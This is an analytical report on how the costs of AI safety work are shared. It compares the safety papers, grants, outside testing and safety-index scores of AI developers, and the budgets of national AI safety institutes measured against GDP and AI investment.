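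For the exploitation hypothesis, citations roughly measure spill-ins, because they show how much other researchers use the work, while the number of papers is closer to a measure of the burden. An OpenAI paper gets nearly twelve times as many citations as a Stanford paper, but there is no reason to think it costs twelve times as much. Paper counts probably still understate the companies' share of the cost, since experiments on large models are expensive.

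#### The share of output that goes to safety

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. These percentages measure only what each group publishes, so the difference may not mean that the companies care slightly more about safety. A company that stops publishing capabilities research raises its safety percentage without doing more safety work. Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the company papers, so the company average mostly describes one firm.

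The two groups study different problems. After adjustment for authorship, the companies wrote 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical uses, while the universities wrote 53 on each. Strauss and colleagues also found that only universities now research ethics and bias. They think commercial incentives are part of the reason, because companies have little to gain from publicising harms that could lead to lawsuits. If so, universities do some of the research that benefits developers least.

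The study cannot test the exploitation hypothesis among developers because it includes no small ones. Its company data are also incomplete. OpenAlex, the public database that supplied most of the papers, contains none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues took Anthropic's papers and research blog posts from its website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta, whose output they probably undercount. They define safety broadly, including privacy, bias and product reliability, and they used a language model to classify the papers.

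### Output and size among developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, including several small ones. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index counts technical research that could help prevent extreme harm from AI, and excludes research on capabilities and on models' factual errors. Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch compiled the list of research up to July 2025. The institute then extended it to May 2026 and added five developers: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

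The table compares these counts with Epoch AI's December 2025 chip estimates (in H100 equivalents), which list xAI as SpaceXAI.

| | Papers, 2023 to May 2026 | AI chips | Papers per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1,190,000 | 3.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 1,583,000 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 1,743,000 | 1.6 |
| Meta | 9 | 996,000 | 0.9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | No estimate | – |
| xAI | 0 | 615,000 | 0 |
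| DeepSeek | 0 | No estimate | – |
| Z.ai | 0 | No estimate | – |
| Mistral | 0 | No estimate | – |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. Among the five developers with chip estimates, these three together had 74% of the chips and published 93% of the papers, which is more than their share by this measure.

The pattern reverses among the three. OpenAI had the most chips, with 28% of the five developers' total, but published the least for its size, with 23% of their papers. Anthropic had 19% of the chips and published 37% of the papers.

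The rank correlation between number of chips and papers per chip is 0.6 for the five developers. The exploitation hypothesis predicts a positive correlation, but chance would produce one at least this high about one time in six. Counting only papers published since January 2025, which better match the date of the chip estimates, doesn't change the ranking or the correlation. Without OpenAI, the largest developer, the correlation is 0.8, but with four developers only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

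Including the other four could strengthen the result. If Alibaba ranked sixth by chips and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral came below it, the correlation for all nine would be about 0.8, high enough to pass the test. But this ranking is an assumption, and much of the correlation would come from small developers with no papers on the list.

Safety papers per dollar of revenue are evidence against the hypothesis. Google, Meta and Alibaba each earn far more than OpenAI or Anthropic but published fewer papers per dollar, and across these five firms the correlation between revenue and papers per dollar is clearly negative. Support for the hypothesis therefore depends on whether a fair share should be based on what a parent company can afford or on the scale of its AI work.

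#### Size or concern?

The companies that publish the most were also more concerned about AI from the start. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. In the 1966 model, an actor that worries more about a threat counts as larger, so greater concern could produce the same pattern as greater size.

If size were the main cause of safety publishing, Meta and xAI should have published much more than they did. Meta had 84% as many chips as Anthropic but published only a fifth as many safety papers. xAI had about half as many chips and published none. It could presumably have afforded to publish some, since SpaceX's purchase of the company in February 2026 valued it at roughly $250 billion.

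xAI also shows that public concern is no guarantee of published research. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Mistral is less informative, because both explanations predict its zero. It is small, and according to the institute its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI.

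In the basic model, one actor supplies nearly all of a cheap public good. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral fit this model because they appear to leave safety research to others. But three companies publish a lot of it, so at least two of them probably have another reason to do so, such as reputation or better products.

#### What a zero means

A developer with no papers on the institute's list may still do safety research. It may keep the results private, build them into its products, or publish work outside the institute's definition. For example, the institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. Stein-Perlman's original list did not cover the five developers the institute added, so more of their older work may be missing.

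Alibaba's low count is not due to a lack of researchers. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Alibaba had published more than 500 papers with universities at leading conferences. The institute lists only four safety papers from Alibaba's cloud division. Even if the list missed several, safety would be a very small part of Alibaba's published research. For DeepSeek or Mistral, it is harder to tell whether a count of zero reflects low priority or limited staff.

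### Whether companies are publishing less

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. This count comes from their corrected version of September 2024, because a coding error had excluded some papers from the first version.

Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability. Another 10 studied robustness, which is how well a model behaves on unusual inputs, and 9 tested for dangerous capabilities. Most of the papers were on subjects where research also improves products or is relatively safe to publish. Delaney and colleagues included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there, so they missed some joint work led by researchers elsewhere.

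Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research in general became less open. Publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held back results for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, so commercial secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

The Future of Life Institute's yearly counts show no such fall in safety research.

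| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The total nearly doubled in 2024 and then levelled off. It would reach about 58 in 2026 if the companies kept up their pace from the first five months, though yearly numbers this small can easily vary by chance. Google DeepMind published fewer safety papers each year until 2025, but it had published seven by May 2026, so the decline may have ended.

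These numbers have not kept up with the companies' growth. Anthropic published safety papers at about the same rate in early 2026 as in 2025, while its revenue was running at about ten times the 2025 level by the second quarter, so its papers per dollar of revenue fell by roughly 90%. This fall is contrary to the exploitation hypothesis, though it may be partly temporary, because research takes longer to expand than sales.

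#### Safety as a share of what companies publish

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke estimated that the safety share of companies' published research rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. He collected 86 posts from Anthropic's website, 59 posts from OpenAI's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else.

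Readers of the post raised several objections:

- Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included.
- Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main AI models. This research is easy to publish, so it makes the safety share look smaller.
- Leading developers rarely publish research that would help others build more capable models, so the published share reveals little about how they divide their researchers' time.

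Finke accepted that he needed to add the missing blog. He had already warned that a blog post and an academic paper are not equivalent, and that Anthropic's safety share might have fallen only because its product teams were publishing more. The institute's counts support this explanation, because Anthropic's yearly number of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Its safety share could still fall if its other publications grew faster.

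The last objection is the most serious, and it applies equally to the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies. More complete publication data would not resolve it, because outsiders would need to know how many researchers and how much computing capacity each company assigns to safety, including for unpublished work.

### The field beyond the large developers

Safety research has grown much faster at academic conferences than on the institute's list of company papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

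The conferences were also growing, so the number of safety papers increased 38-fold but their share only about 13-fold. Silva used a narrow definition of safety research, covering work to align, interpret or secure highly capable AI systems. He excluded general research on reliability and counted most research on social bias as ethics. A wider definition would give higher numbers. The classification is imperfect, and agreement with a second language model on which papers had safety as a main concern was only moderate.

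The Future of Life Institute counted 41 company papers in 2025, about 3% of the 1,282 papers in Silva's count for that year. That figure is too low to use as the companies' share of the field. The institute's list is selective and omits Microsoft and many other firms, though it also includes work that never appeared at a conference. Silva classified papers by title and abstract, which do not show where authors work, so the 1,282 must include some company papers. But even if companies published several times as many papers as the institute counted, most of the conference research would still come from others.

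Strauss and colleagues estimate a higher share for the companies, 37% of safety papers after adjusting for authorship. However, their comparison includes only six universities. Adding the rest of the world's universities would probably lower the companies' share, even if more companies were added too. By either count, the three leading developers dominate safety publishing among AI companies but not in the field as a whole.

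Conference papers are also only part of the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, and that researchers often publish new results as preprints or blog posts. It combines an earlier collection of peer-reviewed research with work from 35 laboratories and individual authors, for a total of 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. Companies and independent non-profit laboratories both publish outside conferences, so Silva's data probably overstate the universities' role.

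#### Who pays for university research

An author's employer does not always pay for the research, so Gnewuch and Ruas examined the funding that papers acknowledged. At the ten AI conferences they studied, industry funded about 10% of papers between 2018 and 2022, and public or non-profit organisations funded 51%. The industry share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, before the recent boom in safety research.

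These figures understate what companies pay, because a paper that employees write during working hours may acknowledge no funder. They also cover AI research as a whole, and safety research may be funded differently. Still, they suggest that taxpayers and charities pay for much of the research that universities publish. A small developer that uses such research relies on taxpayers and charities as well as on larger companies.

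#### Where companies matter most

The companies' role varies widely by topic. Interpretability accounted for 35% of Silva's safety papers, followed by attempts to make models misbehave (19%) and alignment training (18%). If one large company stopped publishing on these topics, a small developer would still have plenty of conference research to draw on.

Without papers from large developers, there would be much less published research on dangerous capabilities. Silva found only 11 conference papers in six years whose main subject was testing for such capabilities. Delaney and colleagues found nine papers on the subject from three companies in two and a half years. The two counts cover different kinds of publication, but they suggest that a few large developers supply a much greater share of this research than of safety research in general. They could be doing more of it because they benefit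 privately and have lower testing costs, even if smaller companies aren't free-riding.

Researchers elsewhere have not filled all the gaps that companies leave. Delaney and colleagues found one company paper on model organisms of misalignment and none on multi-agent safety. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's conference data, 3 are on model organisms and 19 are on multi-agent safety. Some other work will have appeared as preprints and blog posts, but at the leading conferences, researchers outside the large companies have mostly chosen the same popular subjects as the companies.

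## What companies spend on safety beyond publishing

AI companies do not usually publish a safety budget, so outsiders have to work from a few grants, one headcount, some official filings and the companies' answers to a survey. The audited figures cover revenue and total costs, while almost every figure for safety is a company claim or an estimate.

### Staff and computing

Anthropic filed its prospectus with American regulators on 26 October 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Auditors must check the annual accounts in such a filing but not the half-year accounts.

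Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, well above its revenue for that year. If only 1% of the almost $9 billion it spent in the first half of 2026 went to safety, that would be about $90 million. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, two research funds that several companies support, have raised roughly $46 million between them since 2023. A company's largest contribution to safety is therefore probably in its own computing spending, but outsiders can't see how much of that goes to safety.

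The cost of delay is even harder to estimate. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. If the delay eventually cost it 1% of one quarter's revenue at that rate, the loss would be about $115 million, more than twice what the two funds have raised.

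Anthropic seems reluctant to bear much more of this cost alone. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also thought it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so that tone may not be a good guide to what the company does.

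Data on safety staffing are even scarcer. The Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and only Z.ai gave a number. It reported more than ten people in its Safety Center, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but didn't give their sizes. One headcount is not enough to test whether larger companies assign a larger percentage of their staff to safety.

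### Grants to outside researchers

Grants are easier to trace than internal budgets. They are also closer to a pure public good, because the company that paid cannot keep the results from its rivals once an outside researcher publishes them.

#### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. That October, they and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists four of the philanthropic donors (Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations) but gives no amounts for individual contributions.

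The missing amounts matter a great deal. If the eight named donors had each paid $1.25 million, that would have been 3% of Anthropic's 2023 revenue and less than 0.001% of Google's. Investors supplied most of Anthropic's money at the time, so the 3% overstates the burden. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $90 million a day, and the entire fund equaled less than three hours of it.

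The fund has also grown more slowly than its donors. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had together received more than $5 million. It still put the fund's total at over $10 million and said the rest would go to narrowly scoped projects.

#### The Forum's own costs

Fees from member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission* page. Its 2023 tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows total expenses of $1,026,420. That was the Forum's first year, so it has probably spent more since.

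Small developers do not pay these fees, but this is poor evidence of free-riding because they are not eligible to join. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, members must prove that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to tell one another about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had successfully shared such information, but did not say which companies had shared what. A small developer outside the Forum learns of a threat this way only if a member passes it on. The fees therefore buy a partly private benefit, although the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) also describes work on biological risks, cyber risks, security and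 safety frameworks that is meant to help the wider field.

#### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project later raised another £12 million. It has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with a limit of £1 million each.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* values this at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The institute's list of supporters also includes Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, alongside governments and charities, but gives no amounts for them.

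OpenAI joined the fund after others had already put in £15 million. In the 1966 model, an actor gives less when others give more, so a late and fairly large gift is unexpected. This is weak evidence against the model, because nobody knows whether OpenAI would have given more if the fund had been empty. The company also gains goodwill from the British government and from researchers it may want to hire.

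#### Other grants and pledges

The Future of Life Institute looked for other support that the nine developers give to outside safety researchers. Anthropic runs a funded four-month fellowship, and Anthropic and OpenAI both offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000 per award. The institute also credits Google DeepMind with a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, an unverified estimate from a third-party website. The institute found no mentoring scheme or dedicated research grants at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

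Two much larger commitments are only partly for safety in the sense used here. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with at least the first $1 billion due by March 2027. Resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but OpenAI has not told the institute how much each will get.

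| Commitment | Sum | Compared with revenue | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Under 0.2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Company and government statements |
| Google DeepMind's research fund | $5–15 million a year | Under 0.01% of Google's annual revenue | Third-party website |
| Anthropic's work on economic and social effects | $200 million | 4.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Company commitment |
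| OpenAI Foundation, health and resilience | At least $1 billion in a year | Paid by the foundation, not from revenue | Pledge |

The first percentage is an upper limit because OpenAI earned more than Anthropic in 2025. If the foundation spent a tenth of its first $1 billion on safety research, it would spend 13 times what OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. The pledge should not count as safety spending until the foundation reports what it has paid and to whom.

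Companies in the middle of the revenue range give the most for their size, which is not what the exploitation hypothesis predicts. The same is true of published papers. Google earns many times as much as OpenAI, so even $15 million a year would be a smaller share of its revenue than $7.5 million was of OpenAI's. Meta is richer than either OpenAI or Anthropic and appears to have no grant programme. The smallest developers also seem to give nothing, which does fit the hypothesis.

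### Who pays for outside testing

Developers often let outsiders test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The developer and the testers each bear some of the cost, and so do taxpayers, who fund the AI safety institutes.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside testers for their time, whatever they conclude. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models and does not regard this as a financial incentive. It reported no financial ties to the British and American government institutes or to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. For three other testers (Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio) it ruled out only governance ties, which suggests that it pays at least some of them. Meta named eight organisations that worked on its latest model, including the consultancy Deloitte. None of the companies said how much it spent.

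Z.ai commissioned no independent tests before release. Cost is a more likely reason than free-riding, since Z.ai could learn little about its own model from another company's test results. Testing a model for biological or cyber risks takes much the same work whether its developer earns $100 million a year or $100 billion, so a small company would have to spend a far larger share of its revenue to match a large one.

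Public testing can shift some of the burden of safety work from large developers to taxpayers. The British institute tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's. The developers still bear some costs, such as staff time and preparing special versions of their models.

Safety testing is limited by evaluators' capacity as well as by money. METR decided not to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Four of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grant recipients (Apollo Research, SecureBio, Faculty AI and FAR.AI) have also tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The fund's donors help the whole field by paying these groups to develop better tests, but they also enlarge a pool of specialists that they use themselves.

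### Measuring practice instead of spending

Since spending is mostly hidden, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a useful second source. It grades what companies do and disclose. The summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities;
- current harms (9), such as results on safety benchmarks and the handling of incidents;
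- safety frameworks (4), the policies that say how a company will identify and treat severe risks;
- existential safety (4), including plans for controlling very advanced AI;
- governance and accountability (4), such as protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing (10), including voluntary reports and commitments.

Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each graded the areas closest to their expertise, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

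| Developer | Score | Answered the survey | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No |
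| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Yes | No |

A company's score can be high or low relative to what it spends on safety. Publishing a whistleblowing policy improves the score and costs very little. Protecting a model's parameters from theft may be very expensive, but the institute could not assess this protection because companies rarely disclose the details.

#### Does the score rise with size?

A rank correlation with revenue uses only the order of the companies. Google, Meta and Alibaba are clearly the three largest, and Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek are the smallest. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are in between, and their order depends on the year. The table gives a range wherever the order within a group is uncertain.

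| Measure of size | Developers included | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company's revenue | All nine | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Parent company's revenue | The five that answered the survey | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| AI chips | The five with Epoch AI estimates | 0.7 |
| AI chips | All nine, with an assumed order for the other four | 0.75 to 0.88 |

With nine companies, a correlation must be at least 0.60 to pass the usual test for a positive link. The correlation with revenue reaches that level only if OpenAI and Anthropic both earn more than SpaceX, and even then only for some orderings of the three smallest companies. The correlation with chips passes easily for all nine, assuming Alibaba ranks sixth and the three smallest companies rank below it. For the five developers with actual chip estimates, a correlation of at least 0.7 would occur by chance about one time in nine.

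The conclusion depends on how size is measured. Developers that do more AI work tend to have better safety practices, but having a rich parent company seems to make less difference. Google and Meta both score below OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn far less.

Even the strong correlation with chips only weakly supports the exploitation hypothesis, which is about effort relative to size. Dividing the scores by revenue or chips would not measure relative effort, because a score of 2 does not represent twice the effort of a score of 1. Many of the practices also have a largely fixed cost. If a safety framework takes ten people a year to write and test, that is a tiny fraction of a large company's budget. Large companies could therefore score higher while spending a smaller percentage of their resources.

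#### Missing answers

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also notes. They hold the bottom four places, partly because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators and reviewers could use the answers as evidence for many of the others. A company that does good work without publicizing it will therefore look worse than it is. But not answering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the reviewers could still see published research, benchmark results and policies.

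Large companies also tend to disclose more. In *Unmitigated*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of AI risks. They found none for 32% of the top 100. They estimated 62% for the top 1,000, which implies about 65% for those ranked 101 to 1,000. Most of these companies do not develop frontier AI, and acknowledging a risk costs almost nothing, but the difference does suggest that any measure based on public documents, including the index, will favour large companies somewhat.

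Company disclosures may also be a poor guide to the dangers that matter most for frontier AI. In the same study, 85% of the companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes developers that were not listed on a stock exchange, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

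#### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everybody.

The objection has some merit, because companies score higher on one indicator if they stop users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, and stopping them is very hard once the parameters are public. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have weighed the evidence differently.

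But openness does not explain why Mistral came last, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models and scored higher. The institute noted in Mistral's favour that its open models give outside researchers deep access. A company that releases a model's parameters can still publish a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities first.

Mistral's argument is more interesting as a description of who pays. If customers build the safety controls, they bear the cost instead of the developer, and comparisons of developers don't count it. A thousand customers might each pay for similar controls and together spend more than Mistral would have spent building them once. The developer would be relying mostly on its own customers, even though it would appear to be relying on larger rivals.

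### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised, among other things, to publish a framework for assessing and managing severe risks. Large and small signatories made the same promise, which makes it useful for comparing them.

Seven of the nine developers in the index signed. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral, the two smallest by revenue, have not. If publication were unrelated to size, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that the two smallest were the ones that had not published.

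This is suggestive, but the two groups differ in more than size. All five that published belong to American companies, while Z.ai is Chinese and Mistral is French. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy for very advanced AI and has not published it because the field is still so uncertain. The seven are also only some of the signatories, and the pattern could be considerably weaker if a few small companies among the rest kept the promise.

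Publishing a framework may not cost much either. xAI has one, but the reviewers found nothing in it that linked a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model, and the company scored only 0.65. Carrying out a framework costs more, but the evidence that companies do so is mostly their own claims. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its framework, though the institute's grading sheet lists this as still in progress. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said its implementation was still under way.

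Pausing development could cost a developer more than any other safety commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The large developers have kept the commitments that cost them little. A company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost while every rival shares the added safety, so the model would predict reluctance to pause from any developer that is not far larger than the rest.

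Legal requirements are also starting to replace voluntary effort. The institute observed that the five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Frameworks from 2024 and early 2025 are therefore better evidence of what developers will do voluntarily than the later ones.

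## What states spend on AI safety institutes and shared assessments

Britain's AI safety institute has about eight times the budget of the American one, even though the American economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's. Among companies, support for the exploitation hypothesis depended on whether size was measured by chips or revenue. Among states, the known budgets count against it whether size is measured by GDP or by private investment in AI. The comparison omits several large countries, including China and Japan, whose figures might change the result.

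### Yearly budgets and announced totals

Britain started its institute with £100 million in 2023, and the government promised to keep the yearly budget at its 2024–25 level until 2030. The UK AI Security Institute now puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Brussels think tank CFG, lists the £100 million beside a note that funding is secure until 2030. This could be misread as £100 million spread over seven years, or about £14 million a year, which is less than a quarter of the institute's figure.

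The American institute has changed its name twice. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, and depends on Congress for money each year. Four different figures for its budget are in circulation:

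- $10 million is the part of NIST's $55 million for AI that Congress set aside for the centre in fiscal year 2026, according to a letter from House members (2026).
- $11 million is the current level according to two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*.
- $15 million is the estimate of IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre received over two years.
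- $56 million is the amount for all of NIST's AI work in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. This includes a separate AI programme in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The $11 million figure is the best one for comparison, because it covers the centre alone and leaves out temporary money.

The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027. IFP gives the request as $27 million, and the difference is mostly an adjustment for inflation. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but an authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives $1.1 billion for NIST and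 no figure for the centre. Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), so the larger sums are still proposals.

In the table below, a dash means the figure is missing, not zero. The European, Canadian and Singaporean totals come from CFG, so they date from 2024 or earlier.

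| | Home of the institute | Announced total | Yearly amount | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science ministry | £100 million at the start | £66 million | Over 100 technical staff |
| United States | NIST | None | $11 million | Some of the 82 full-time posts in NIST's AI work |
| European Union | European Commission | €46.5 million for set-up | €9.3 million, if over five years | – |
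| Canada | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | – |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million set-up grant (2022) | S$10 million, if over five years | – |
| Australia | Industry department | A$29.9 million | A$7.5 million, if over four years | – |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – | – |
| France | Two public research bodies | – | – | – |
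| South Korea | A public electronics research institute | – | – | – |
| India | A network of universities and other partners | – | – | – |
| China | A coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks | – | – | – |

Only Britain's institute gives a clear yearly figure. The yearly amounts for the EU, Singapore and Australia depend on assumptions about how long the money has to last. CFG did not know how much of Singapore's 2022 grant was left by 2024, and it described the funding in Japan and France as unclear. The institutes without figures are mostly part of larger public bodies or networks, where the cost of safety work is hard to separate from the cost of the host's other work.

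The EU's entry is also the least comparable. Its AI Office both tests models and enforces the EU's AI law, and CFG argued that it was not really an AI safety institute. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its safety unit, whereas the British institute had published its first progress report after 81 days.

Figures for staff are even harder to find than figures for budgets. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee in the American government at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $11 million would pay for 31 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside contractors. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the British science ministry. The £66 million figure understates the resources the institute uses, because it has priority access to public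 computing worth over £1.5 billion, which is counted elsewhere in the government's accounts.

### Budgets relative to size

The next table converts the yearly amounts to dollars at rounded exchange rates and divides them by rounded estimates of GDP for 2025.

| | GDP | Yearly budget | Budget per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.6 trillion | $11 million | $0.36 |
| European Union | $21.1 trillion | $11 million | $0.51 |
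| United Kingdom | $4.0 trillion | $88 million | $22 |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $7 million | $3.2 |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $5 million | $2.7 |
| Singapore | $0.6 trillion | $7 million | $13 |

For its size, Britain spends about 60 times as much on its AI safety institute as the United States does. IFP reached a similar result, calculating that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's institute as a fraction of total government spending.

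Across these six budgets, the rank correlation between GDP and budget per dollar of GDP is −0.6, whereas the exploitation hypothesis predicts a positive correlation. The budgets therefore do not support the hypothesis. They also do not establish that smaller states generally spend more relative to GDP, because a correlation this low would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The correlation depends on which states are included, but it stays negative. It is −0.3 without the United States and −0.3 without the EU. Without Britain it is −0.9, because the other five are in almost exactly the reverse of the predicted order. The assumed funding periods matter less. Singapore's grant would have to cover about twenty years for its yearly share of GDP to fall to Canada's, and the EU would still rank fifth if its money covered three years instead of five.

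The United States has about half of the six states' combined GDP but provides under 9% of the money, while Britain has 7% of the GDP and provides 68%. In NATO in 1960, by contrast, the American share of military spending was larger than the American share of income. In the alliance data, the largest state nearly always spent the most in absolute terms, but the United States does not in the AI comparison.

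The elasticity of these budgets with respect to GDP is only about 0.13, whereas proportionate sharing would give 1. With six observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 1.1. Since the interval just includes 1, even these lopsided budgets do not quite rule out that states generally share the cost in proportion to GDP and that Britain is a very unusual exception.

#### Dividing by AI investment

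Private investment in AI is a rough measure of a state's AI capacity. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index put it at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain for 2024. The American centre's budget is about $100 per million dollars of private AI investment in the country, while the British institute's is nearly $20,000.

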